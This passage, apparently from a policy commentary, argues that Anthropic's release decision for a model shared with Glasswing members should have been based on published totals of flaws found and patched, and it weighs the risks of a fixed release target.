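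A better release rule would give more weight to defenders' progress. Anthropic could have asked Glasswing's members how many serious flaws they had found, how many had patches, and how quickly customers were installing the patches, then published the totals before setting a release date. A fixed target would be a mistake, because one slow software maker could hold up a useful model for everyone, and a rival might release a similar one in the meantime. But even rough totals would have let outsiders judge whether a third month was likely to help much more than the second.
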